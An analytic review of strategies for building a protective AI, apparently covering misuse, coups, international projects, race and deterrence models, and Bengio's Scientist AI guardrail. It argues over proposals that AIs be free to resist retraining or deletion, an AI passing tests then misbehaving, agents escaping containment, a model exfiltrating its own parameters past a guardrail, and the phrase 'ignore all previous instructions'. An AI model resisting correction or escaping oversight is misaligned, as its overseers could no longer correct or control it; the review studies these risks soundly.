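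Alignment also comes in degrees. A partly aligned defence AI might be reliable enough to stop viruses and never seize power for itself, yet too unreliable to carry out a president's plan for dictatorship, which would take many steps over many months. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see this as a possible way to avoid both catastrophes, but they warn that partial alignment could also combine the two dangers. The AI might obey well enough to release one terrible weapon and still be likely to escape control. Hunting down a runaway AI is also a long task with many steps, so an AI that couldn't reliably carry out a coup may not be reliable enough to provide this protection either.

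The last choice is between static and dynamic alignment, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call them. A statically aligned AI shares its controllers' current aims but need not follow them if they change, whereas a dynamically aligned one does. Suppose a static defence AI aims to protect the country's constitution as it stands on the day the AI goes into service. If a later president decides to abolish elections, the static AI will not help, but a dynamic AI that serves the president will. If voters lawfully amend the constitution, however, the static AI will go on defending the old one, perhaps against the voters, and so become misaligned even though it has not changed. Static alignment therefore carries more risk of takeover by the AI, and dynamic alignment more risk of misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung leave open which kind current training produces. Teaching a model to follow any instruction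 seems to produce dynamic alignment, while fitting it to a particular set of human preferences seems to produce static alignment.

### Training methods that make misuse easier

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung look at several methods developers use to make models behave well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and developers train it towards the preferred ones. Constitutional AI is a variation in which another model supplies the comparisons. Representation engineering changes patterns of activity inside the model that are linked to traits such as honesty or power-seeking.

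They think all of these methods plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely by making AI carry out instructions more reliably, whether the aims are good or bad. A would-be dictator needs that reliability to seize power and would have little use for an unpredictable AI. The developers of constitutional AI acknowledged that it makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding wordings that get past the refusals, and a small amount of further training can remove them. How much damage someone can do depends on their access. Anyone who can type to a model can try different wordings. Retraining it requires at least a service that allows fine-tuning, and changing its internal activity requires the model's parameters, which only the developer has unless somebody steals or publishes them. With a national defence AI, the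 government would probably have the fullest access, so the people best placed to use the AI for a coup would also be best placed to remove its refusals.

Corrigibility, or openness to correction, raises a similar problem. Many safety researchers want AI to be corrigible because the first version will probably contain mistakes, but whoever controls the corrections can also give it new and worse aims. An extremely capable agent with a firm goal of resisting misuse would probably succeed, but it might also resist legitimate correction. An AI with no goals of its own could not refuse anybody. For this reason, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suspect that making AI less of an agent lowers the risk of misalignment but raises the risk of misuse.

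Robustness research looks to them like an exception. It aims to keep a model's behaviour stable in unfamiliar situations and when users try to trick it, and it doesn't give operators a new way to steer the model. They also see promise in AI control (preventing harm even from an AI that is trying to cause it) and in social measures such as outside risk assessments, clear legal liability and less racing between developers. Better governance can often reduce both risks.

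This argument is based on how the methods work and supported by experience with today's language models. It makes a good case that obedience is transferable, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't estimate how much any method raises the chance of a coup or lowers the chance of an AI takeover. As they say, alignment could increase misuse and still be worth doing.

### Rules against coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes how a handful of people could use such systems to seize a state, even an established democracy. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI loyal only to them. Developers could give a system a secret loyalty that passes every security test and affects its behavior only after the military has deployed it. Or a few insiders could have sole use of AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy and weapons design.

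They recommend that AI projects set and enforce rules against misuse, audit models for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several groups so that no small group has sole access. They also recommend that governments adopt principles for their own use of AI and buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. Under these rules, the country's defence AI would refuse an order to arrest legislators, and the legislature might have a comparable AI to examine what the ministry was doing.

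The weakness of these rules is that they have to restrain the government itself. A dispute in the United States tested a modest version of them, a supplier's conditions on how the military could use its product. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the AI company Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. After talks failed, the Pentagon formally notified Anthropic on 4 March 2026 that it considered the company a supply-chain risk. Rosen (2026), an Oxford specialist in technology policy, calls this an unprecedented move against an American company. In August a federal judge in San Francisco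 found one of two designations unlawful. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, ruling that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to consider continued use of Claude in its systems a security risk.

A supplier can refuse, but it may lose the customer to another supplier. Customers who buy from several suppliers can switch more easily. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend using several suppliers to protect against one company's secret loyalties, but this also weakens any one company's power to refuse. It isn't obvious that companies should have that power. CEPA sees the question as whether governments or the firms that build AI should decide how it is used in war, and a firm that could veto a country's defence would not answer to voters. Legislation would be a better place for such limits than a contract. But a contract that allows "all lawful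 purposes" protects people only as well as the law does, and someone planning a coup may intend to change the law or ignore it.

### A project that several governments run

If no single government can be trusted with the AI, several could own it together. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out a detailed plan modelled on Intelsat, the organisation through which governments jointly ran communications satellites. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The project would eventually build superintelligence too. Its founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, and they would ban the training of frontier models outside the project. Non-member countries that stopped such training would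 get a share of the benefits, while those that didn't would lose all trade in AI.

The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone. Major decisions, including what aims the AI should have and whether to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founders, so the United States would have to persuade at least five of the other eight. The founders' leaders would all have access to switches that shut down the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and nobody could decrypt it unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

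One argument for this arrangement is that few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so a coalition is less likely to become a dictatorship than a randomly chosen member is. Forethought also expects that a monopoly could pause for months when something looked wrong, because it would have no close competitor. That would help with misalignment as well as misuse.

Encryption protects a stored model better than a running one. In ordinary use a computer has to decrypt a model to run it, so once the founders had approved deployment, working copies would be running on American soil under American guard. The founders would then depend on the off switches, which would have to work against a government that held both the buildings and the AI. The six governments may also not agree in time, since Bostrom thinks a defender might have only hours or days of warning. If they gave permission in advance,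 they would lose much of their control over how the AI was used.

The plan also leaves most of humanity without a real say, which Forethought calls unjust but possibly unavoidable. Forethought concedes that the project is less likely to include China than a UN-led one, and that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict. Larger training runs would bring AGI sooner, but Forethought would gladly accept that in exchange for more control over AGI's development. It presents the proposal as tentative and almost certainly wrong in its details.

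### Several holders that check one another

Several institutions or countries could each have their own AI instead of sharing one. Rulers have long divided their armed forces into rival bodies so that no single commander can seize the state. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* says that dividing AI in a similar way is useful only if no single coalition can disable every means of recovery.

Suppose our country has three ways to regain control of its defence AI. The ministry can cancel the AI's passwords, a court can order a shutdown, or a rival agency can cut the AI off from the network. If all three depend on the same cloud computing company, anyone who controls that company can block them all. In mathematics, a hitting set is a group that includes at least one essential participant from every route, and here the smallest hitting set has one member. Adding a fourth route through the same company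 would not help against an attacker who controlled the company. Moving the agency's route to separate equipment would help, because an attacker would then need to control at least two participants to block every route.

Rivalry between countries is harder to organise. It might stop any one of them from ruling the world, but each government could still use its AI to build a dictatorship at home. Friederich also doubts that deterrence would work as it has with nuclear weapons. Unlike a nuclear attack, an AI attack could be gradual, covert and deniable, so the victim might not know when to retaliate or against whom. Each additional country with such an AI is also another that might lose control of it.

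### An AI that answers to nobody in particular

Friederich's solution is to give up on obedience. If liberal democracies allow AGI at all, he proposes that they develop it over generations as a shared institution that respects human rights and contributes to everyone's welfare without trying to do what any particular person wants. He calls this relationship symbiosis and compares the AI to a constitutional court and to a university, whose norms help it resist powerful people who want to steer research for their own ends. A defence AI of this kind would refuse to jam the opposition's phones and would resist a president who tried to retrain it.

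He suggests that developers might also improve alignment by requiring only that an AI's aims be compatible with human welfare. If they deploy only AI that seems perfectly obedient, an AI with other aims has a reason to hide them. Under the looser requirement, it would have less reason to hide harmless aims, though still strong reason to hide harmful ones.

Sekatskaya goes further and proposes a social contract between humans and AI. Advanced AIs would have a right to continued existence, and deleting one would be a crime. They would own their parameters and the computers they needed, and could refuse to work for people acting in bad faith. In return they would pay taxes, answer to the law and contribute to the economy. Sekatskaya argues that people can't permanently control something faster and more intelligent than they are, and that threatening it with deletion or retraining gives it a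 motive to deceive them. An AI whose existence was secure would have less to gain from rebellion.

Both proposals deal with the president by making the AI independent, which brings back the danger of misalignment. An AI that can refuse a dictator can also refuse a legislature, a court or the engineers who have found a fault in it. Friederich recognises that its independent goals might conflict catastrophically with human welfare. Under Sekatskaya's contract, retraining an AI without its consent would violate its rights, so people would give up their main way to correct such goals.

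Sekatskaya argues that AIs would keep to the contract because they would depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, war would be risky for them, and other AIs would help suppress any that broke the rules. But the dependence would end if robots took over the physical work, which Sekatskaya accepts might eventually happen. The other AIs might also gain more by joining a rebellion than by stopping it. And people would have to judge from an AI's behaviour whether it was keeping to the contract, yet Sekatskaya's own argument against control is that good behaviour can be a strategic pretence.

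Sekatskaya concedes that nothing can guarantee peace, but argues that the contract is better than an attempt at control that is bound to fail. Even if that is right, it supports the contract only once such AIs exist. It doesn't show that anyone should create one for protection, and Sekatskaya agrees that a permanent worldwide freeze would be safest if anybody could enforce it. A director who switched on an independent defence AI would have to be confident beforehand that its aims were good, because it might be impossible to change them afterwards.

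## Models of when building a protective AI lowers the total risk

How confident the director would have to be depends on how dangerous the world is without the system. Once someone has put numbers on that danger and on the danger from the system itself, the director can compare them with arithmetic.

### A formula for the total risk

Choose a period, such as the next 20 years, and define four quantities:

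- *r* is the chance that other people's AI, or another dangerous technology, causes a catastrophe in that period if nobody builds a protective AI.
- *m* is the chance that the protective AI causes a catastrophe because its aims are wrong.
- *u* is the chance that the people who hold it misuse it catastrophically.
- *s*, which has a new meaning here, is the share of *r* that the protective AI removes.

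If the director leaves the system off, the risk is *r*. If the director turns it on, the world avoids catastrophe only if the AI doesn't cause one (1 − *m*), its holders don't cause one (1 − *u*), and no outside danger gets past the defence (1 − (1 − *s*)*r*). If these are independent, their chances multiply:

Total risk = 1 − (1 − *m*)(1 − *u*)(1 − (1 − *s*)*r*)

Building the AI lowers the risk when this total is less than *r*. Even an AI that defends perfectly (*s* = 1) raises the risk if its own dangers, *m* and *u*, add up to more than *r*.

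The numbers in this example are all invented. Suppose outside dangers carry a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe each year, so over 20 years *r* is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent. Let *u* be 5 per cent and *s* be 90 per cent.

| Choice | Risk of catastrophe over 20 years |
|---|---|
| Never build | 33% |
| Build now, *m* = 10% | 17% |
| Build now, *m* = 30% | 36% |
| Wait five years while *m* falls from 30% to 10%, then build | 25% |

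Building now lowers the risk only if *m* is below about 27 per cent. If *m* is 30 per cent, waiting is the best of these choices, even though it leaves the world unprotected for five years.

Fairly small changes in the assumptions reverse these answers. If the outside risk were above about 5 per cent a year, building at once would beat waiting. If five years of research lowered *m* only to 21 per cent, waiting would beat building now but would be slightly worse than never building. With *m* at 10 per cent, the AI would have to remove at least a third of the outside risk to be worth building. If news of the project made rivals hurry and doubled the outside risk during the five-year wait, the total would rise from 25 to about 32 per cent, leaving almost no benefit from the project.

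The formula also treats all catastrophes as equally bad. Suppose a takeover by the AI would kill everyone, while the outside catastrophes would typically kill a tenth of humanity. Then an AI with *m* at 10 per cent would kill at least 10 per cent of humanity in expectation, compared with about 3 per cent if it were left off. Someone who considers extinction far worse than other disasters should therefore require a much lower *m* than the table suggests.

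### Risks that build up and risks taken once

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks, which other writers call transition risks. People face a state risk for as long as they stay in a situation, such as living below a dam that might burst, so the risk grows with time. They face a transition risk once, when they move from one situation to another. In the example, *r* is a state risk and *m* is mostly a transition risk. The misuse risk, *u*, is harder to classify. If an obedient AI stays dangerous for as long as it exists, as Friederich thinks, *u* should also grow with time. At 1 per cent a year, it would reach 18 per cent over 20 years, and the total risk of building now with *m* at 10 per cent would rise from 17 to 29 per cent.

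*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) derives a rule for when to stop waiting. Let the state risk be *λ* per year, and let research reduce the transition risk, *q*, by a proportion *κ* each year. A short delay gains *κq*, because the transition becomes safer, and loses *λ*(1 − *q*), because a state catastrophe may strike first and destroy the chance of a good outcome. The gain and the loss are equal when

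*q* = *λ* / (*λ* + *κ*)

People should wait while the transition risk is above this level and go ahead once it is below. If the state risk is 0.1 per cent a year and research removes 10 per cent of the transition risk each year, the threshold is about 1 per cent. If the state risk is instead 2 per cent a year, as in the invented example, the threshold is about 16 per cent. These thresholds are probably too high, because the model assumes that a successful superintelligence ends the state risk for good and that nobody misuses it.

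Binder also points out that most governments care more about their own survival than about humanity's. A government that fears a nuclear attack faces a larger *λ* than humanity does, so it will accept a more dangerous AI. Safety research can therefore backfire. Suppose humanity should accept a transition risk of at most 1 per cent, one government will accept up to 16 per cent, and a new technique cuts the risk from 20 per cent to 10. The government now deploys an AI it would otherwise have held back, and exposes everyone to ten times the risk humanity should accept.

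### How long to wait

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) favoured patience. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading guide to the book, he judged the risk of remaining in the world before AI (state risk) to be low compared with the risk of the transition to AI (step risk). His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) argues that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting, and compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation.

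The state risk in this paper is each living person's chance of dying from any cause, including old age. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately raises life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. If a successful superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, that limit would be 33 per cent.

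When safety improves with time, delaying a launch can be better than launching immediately. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for many combinations of risk and progress. If research removes 10 per cent of the risk each year, the best delay is eight months for an AI that starts with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, and about nine years for one that starts at 50 per cent. The best delay is short when safety improves very fast, because the work is soon done, and when it improves very slowly, because waiting achieves little. But if the starting risk is very high and there is almost no progress, the best delay can exceed 50 years.

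These results depend mainly on what counts as a state risk. For an AI that starts at 20 per cent, with the same 10 per cent annual progress, Binder's rule gives a wait of about 29 years when the only state risk is a 0.1 per cent annual chance of extinction. Bostrom's wait of eight months comes from nearly the same mathematics, but it counts deaths from old age as a state risk. Someone deciding whether to build an AI to prevent catastrophes should leave those deaths out, unless it would also cure ageing and is being built partly for that purpose.

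In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says openly that he considers only the interests of people alive today. One reader objected that people would quote the paper's surgery metaphor as a general case for speed, although the calculation leaves out almost every moral and practical problem. A reply defended the narrow scope as one part of a more complex ethical view. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

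The later models in the paper are more relevant to the director because they separate the time before a powerful AI exists from a pause between building it and using it. Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest just after the AI exists, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. In his main scenarios, the first four months of this work remove about 30 per cent of the risk. He concludes that developers should move quickly towards the capability and then pause for months or a few years before full use, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice to hurry depends on that assumed burst of progress and on somebody being able to pause afterwards. He thinks a leading developer could use its lead to take precautions with relatively few side effects, but he estimates that current leads are a few months.

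He also lists ways a pause could go wrong. Development might move to less scrupulous countries or into secret military projects. Hardware might keep improving, so that AI advances explosively when the pause ends. The pause might become permanent, or require a police apparatus that makes the world more totalitarian. In the formula, the first two problems would raise *r* during the pause or *m* at its end.

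### Whether safety work only postpones the failure

All these models treat safer AI as an improvement, but Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, construct an argument that it may make things worse. They compare it to lending chalk to a climber who is bound to slip eventually. With a better grip, the climber gets higher before slipping, so a fall that would have caused bruises is fatal. They suppose that AI will sooner or later fail seriously, that the expected damage grows with the AI's power, and that precautions delay the first failure until the AI is more powerful. On these assumptions, precautions make the expected outcome worse.

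The argument applies especially strongly to the director's system. If the system works without fault for ten years, governments will connect it to more of their defences, and a failure in the eleventh year could disable all of them. A precaution that delays failure lowers the expected harm only if it reduces the chance of failure by a larger factor than the delay increases the damage. Suppose that without the precaution, an early failure is certain and kills 10,000 people, and that with it, there is a 1 per cent chance of a later failure that kills ten million. The precaution would raise expected deaths from 10,000 to 100,000.

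Optimists deny that failure is certain, because safety may improve faster than AI grows more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues reply that precautions depend on fallible people and equipment, that each step towards perfect safety is harder than the last, and that causing destruction doesn't require such precision. They add that even if safety kept pace with danger, a chance lapse would eventually let danger overtake it.

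That makes failure likely over an unlimited time, but not certain. An AI with a constant 10 per cent yearly chance of failure would almost surely fail eventually, but one whose yearly chance started at 10 per cent and halved every year would have about an 81 per cent chance of never failing. The dispute with the optimists is therefore about how quickly the yearly risk falls, and we can't determine that from general remarks about human fallibility.

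Another reply is that people could limit the damage, for instance by keeping the AI off some networks. The paper argues that the same fallible people would run these measures, and that repairing harm is often harder than preventing it. But it accepts that a measure could be worthwhile if it both prevents failures and makes them less harmful.

Other critics say the argument covers only the first failure. If a large accident is coming anyway, preventing a small one before it makes the first accident bigger but still saves lives. People may also learn from an accident, though Cappelen and colleagues reply that the same reasoning would apply to the next round of development.

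The analogy also fits protective AI imperfectly, because a fall ends the climb, while an accident with one group's AI may not end anyone's research. If other groups continue, refusing to make the director's system safer allows an accident without keeping AI weak. The argument is strongest where an early failure would persuade everyone to stop, which depends on politics.

### What happens when several groups race

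The director's own choices affect *m*, since a laboratory can skip precautions to save time. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model this choice in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each of *n* teams has some ability at building AI, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins the race. The winner's chance of avoiding disaster equals its safety level. When *μ* is large, ability affects who wins much more than skipping precautions does. Enmity between teams, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

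The paper finds the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing its own safety level alone. If nobody knows any team's ability, including their own, the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. With *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% |
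| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's ability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because each has a smaller chance of winning and so loses less by being reckless. But more teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Lower enmity between teams always reduces the danger.

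Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when all the teams know one another's abilities. The winner's safety level is then its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader with a rival close behind takes large risks. Without that knowledge, a close rival doesn't put this pressure on the leader. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also suggests that relative position causes risk-taking, in its case among human participants who were behind.

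In the 2013 model, each team chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to what the others do. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms watch each other and can stop at any time. When the danger is high compared with the profits, each firm wants to stop if the other will. If each can see immediately that its rival has stopped, both stop by a definite point. If the news travels slowly enough, both may race forever, and disaster is then certain. Information makes the firms safer in this model because each can respond to the other's stopping by stopping too.

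They find an exception when each firm has only moderate trust that its rival is rational. Slightly faster monitoring can then make things worse, because each firm is tempted to keep going until it sees the other stop. Much faster monitoring restores the good outcome. If trust is low, both firms always race to disaster. Demanding transparency between laboratories could therefore help or harm, depending on how fast and reliable the monitoring is and what the laboratories already believe about one another.

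Fudenberg and Koh (2026) apply similar reasoning to pacing in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate, and the risk of disaster grows as the leading AI gets further ahead of safety. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, they can pace themselves and racing is no longer an equilibrium. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Faster safety research favours pacing but never rules out racing completely. Hidden progress makes pacing harder, because a firm can build up a larger lead before its rival reacts.

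The firms in this model care about disaster only because it ends their profits. Real executives may also care about other people's lives, which would make pacing easier. But the model has only two firms, while the director faces three rival groups, one of them careless.

### The case against racing

Supporters of a national race for AI often describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) illustrate this with payoffs in which a country that races alone gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do.

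Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject these payoffs. They argue that a race makes AI takeover, misuse, preventive war and the gradual collapse of institutions more likely, and that the winner would suffer from these too. They also doubt that the first country to build such AI could dominate the others. If these points lower the value of racing alone from 4 to, say, 2.5, each country prefers restraint as long as the other is restrained. The problem is then a lack of trust, which inspections or credible promises might solve, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each country would still gain by cheating.

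They accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but think such certainty is implausible, partly because each country influences what the other does. The argument for racing that best survives this criticism is that researchers may need advanced AI to learn how to align it, in which case going slowly also delays the safety work. Bostrom's assumed burst of progress rests on the same idea. But such a burst helps only if developers stop to use it, which would be hard for a country in a close race.

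### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

States might also deter each other from seizing a monopoly on superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close, as Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Sabotage could range from secretly corrupting a training run to attacking data centres. To keep the arrangement stable, they suggest that states announce in advance how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities and let other states see what happens inside them.

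*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the central argument that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. Powerful states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so it is better to set rules for it. Successful deterrence would lower *r* in the formula without anyone having to run a protective AI. Deterrence would also threaten the director's project, because a foreign government could not easily tell an AI built for defence from one built for conquest.

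A simple calculation shows how likely sabotage must be to deter a state from pursuing a project. Let *G* be what the state gains if the project succeeds, *L* what it loses if sabotage destroys the project, and *p* the chance of such sabotage. The state holds back only if *p* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *L*). If *G* is nine times *L*, *p* must exceed 90 per cent. But sabotage succeeds only if the rival notices the project, dares to attack it, and carries out the attack successfully. If the chance of each step is 80 per cent, *p* is only about 51 per cent.

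The objections mostly concern these chances. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliably observing a rival's progress is harder than the proposal assumes. Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI the way inspectors count missiles, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead and both enter a war expecting to win. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* accepts the description of the strategic problem but questions whether the threats would be credible, and argues that the red lines are unclear and impossible to monitor.

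AI improves gradually, without an event as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. A government that strikes early may hit an ordinary commercial data centre. If it waits for proof, the rival may already have copied the finished model elsewhere. Rapid self-improvement by AI would leave even less time for a well-timed strike. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, shares Friederich's doubt that a victim would know whom to retaliate against, and adds that the victim may be unable to retaliate at all.

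Sabotage could lead to escalation even if it works. A state that loses a vital project to an air strike may retaliate with missiles. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, thinks technologists tend to overstate how AI will transform deterrence, and points to more cautious views. If superintelligence gives a smaller advantage than Hendrycks and his co-authors believe, *G* is smaller and states are easier to deter. But they also have less reason to risk a war to stop a rival from building it, so the threat of sabotage is less believable.

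### When the inputs are guesses

Nobody has measured *r*, *m*, *u* or *s*, and plausible guesses lead to opposite answers. With *u* at 5 per cent and *s* at 90 per cent, the director should build now only if *m* is below about 4 per cent when outside dangers carry a risk of 0.5 per cent a year, but that threshold rises to about 60 per cent when they carry 5 per cent a year. Sensible people could hold either view of the outside risk, and the formula cannot be used to decide between them. The race models have the same limitation, since nobody has measured the enmity between laboratories or their trust in one another. Bostrom himself recommends not dwelling too much on his specific numbers.

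Wrong guesses about *m* matter more because the least cautious group may decide for everyone. Suppose *m* is really 30 per cent, above the break-even point of 27 per cent, but five groups each have a 20 per cent chance of underestimating it enough to build. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one group builds is about 67 per cent. If they had known *m*, the formula would have correctly shown all five that they should not build.

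A single figure for *m* can also hide the value of learning more about it. Suppose the director's 30 per cent is the average of two equally likely values, 5 per cent and 55 per cent. In the original example, building now carries a 36 per cent risk and never building 33 per cent. If one year of testing could reveal which value is right, the director could build only if *m* is 5 per cent, and the risk would fall to about 24 per cent. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* models weaker tests, which a dangerous AI can pass by luck, and finds much smaller benefits. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. Neither calculation accounts for an AI that recognises the test and behaves well until it is over.

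## Proofs and prototypes of AI that predicts but does not act

An AI has a reason to behave well during a test and badly afterwards only if it has aims that the test would expose. Several researchers therefore want to build very capable AI that has no aims of its own, or to let an AI act only after a check that people can trust. Without making the AI weak, either approach might make very small the chance, *m*, that a protective AI causes a catastrophe because its aims are wrong. The danger claim would then be false for misalignment, though people could still misuse the AI.

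In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a design of the first kind, which they call Scientist AI. They trace dangerous aims to the two main ways of training today's models, reward and imitation. A trainer can teach a bear cub tricks by rewarding it with fish, but a grown bear can take the fish for itself. Similarly, an AI that understood how its rewards reached it might seize control of them, and then stop anyone from switching it off. A model trained to imitate human text may also learn to deceive and to try to stay alive, because people do both. In September 2026, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* described agents that had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and had coordinated towards goals nobody had specified.

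### Explanations and probabilities

A Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates explanations for what people have observed and gives each one a probability. An inference machine answers questions by averaging over those explanations.

Suppose patients in one city have an unusual fever. The world model gives a 70 per cent chance to a familiar virus that spreads poorly, 25 per cent to contaminated water and 5 per cent to an engineered virus. A health official asks whether the illness will reach other cities within a month. The chance is 2 per cent if the cause is the familiar virus, practically zero if it is the water, and 90 per cent if it is the engineered virus. The inference machine's answer is 0.70 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.90, or about 6 per cent. A system that considered only the most likely explanation would answer 2 per cent, because it would ignore the engineered virus,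 which accounts for most of the risk.

Nobody can list every possible explanation, so a neural network has to approximate the average. Bengio and colleagues expect the approximation to improve with more computing power, which would make the system safer as it grew. By contrast, they expect agents to become more misaligned as they become more capable.

Proponents of Scientist AI argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways of acting on the world, and goals. Scientist AI is meant to have intelligence without goals. Its only action is to output a probability, and it keeps no memory from one question to the next, so it has nowhere to store a long-term plan.

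This would be enough for some protective work. The laboratory's director could ask which of a thousand candidate vaccines was most likely to work, and people could make and test it. Shutting down a runaway AI that copies itself from server to server is different, because somebody or something has to act within minutes.

### Blocking an agent's action

For work of that kind, Bengio and colleagues suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail. An agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and the system blocks it if the estimate is above a threshold.

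Suppose the director's defence AI is an agent with such a guardrail, which blocks any action that raises the chance of serious harm by 1 percentage point or more. The agent proposes to install an emergency software patch in 200 hospitals. The guardrail estimates a 3 per cent chance of serious harm with the patch and 0.5 per cent without it, a rise of 2.5 points, so it blocks the patch. Engineers later find that the patch would have worked perfectly, so the block was a false alarm that left the hospitals open to attack in the meantime.

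The agent next asks to send a routine-looking archive to a contractor. The estimated probability of harm is 0.3 per cent if it sends the archive and 0.1 per cent if it doesn't, so the guardrail allows the request. This is a missed harm, because the archive contains a copy of the agent's own parameters, which is now outside the director's control.

A stricter threshold catches more harmful actions but also blocks more harmless ones. Suppose the agent proposes 100,000 actions, 100 of them harmful. If the guardrail catches 90 per cent of the harmful actions and blocks 2 per cent of the harmless ones, it misses 10 harmful actions and raises about 2,000 false alarms. With a stricter threshold, it might catch 98 per cent of the harmful actions but block 10 per cent of the harmless ones, missing 2 harmful actions and raising almost 10,000 false alarms.

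The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If letting a harmful action through is *K* times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the guardrail should block whenever the probability of harm exceeds 1/(*K* + 1). For an office assistant, *K* might be 1,000 and the threshold about 0.1 per cent. But if a defence AI has to act quickly to stop a pandemic, a needless block may lead to many deaths. If *K* falls to 10, the threshold rises to about 9 per cent. A protective AI would therefore need a looser guardrail than an ordinary AI, when its actions matter most.

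Because the system's estimates can be wrong, Bengio and colleagues would use a stricter threshold whenever an estimate was uncertain. *AI Safety: Not Optional, Not Later* (2026) treats the guardrail as one layer of protection, combined with independent verification and operational controls. Extra layers help most when they fail for different reasons; a second copy of the same model would probably have missed the archive too.

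### Separating facts from claims

The guardrail's reliability depends on its honesty. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to train an honest one. In this version of the design, an Explainer proposes explanations, and a Predictor estimates how likely each one is to be true and answers the original question.

Before training, software would sort all the data into two kinds of record. Factual observations are direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs that have run, and proven statements. Everything else becomes a communication act, a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. For example, the Flat Earth Society claims that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards, and the data would record only that the society published this claim in 2025. The Predictor would have to estimate the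 probability that the claim is true.

For every claim in the data, the Explainer must offer "the claim is true" as a possible reason somebody made it. Suppose the researchers in a clinical trial, several doctors and hundreds of patients all report that a drug works. The simplest explanation may be that it does work, since that one fact would account for all the reports. If every favourable report came from people the manufacturer had paid, the payments might explain them better. The Predictor would learn about truth this way, even where nobody had labelled the right answer.

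The same sorting should make the system harder to trick. A chatbot may obey a user who types "ignore all previous instructions", but the Predictor would receive only a record that somebody wrote those words.

Bengio and colleagues specify what the sorting must achieve but give no finished method. They also assume without proof that the Predictor will learn the intended meaning of factual statements in areas such as politics, where almost all the data are people's claims. A guardrail has to answer questions in such areas, such as whether an official who received a certain message would switch off a safety system.

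### Training that ignores consequences

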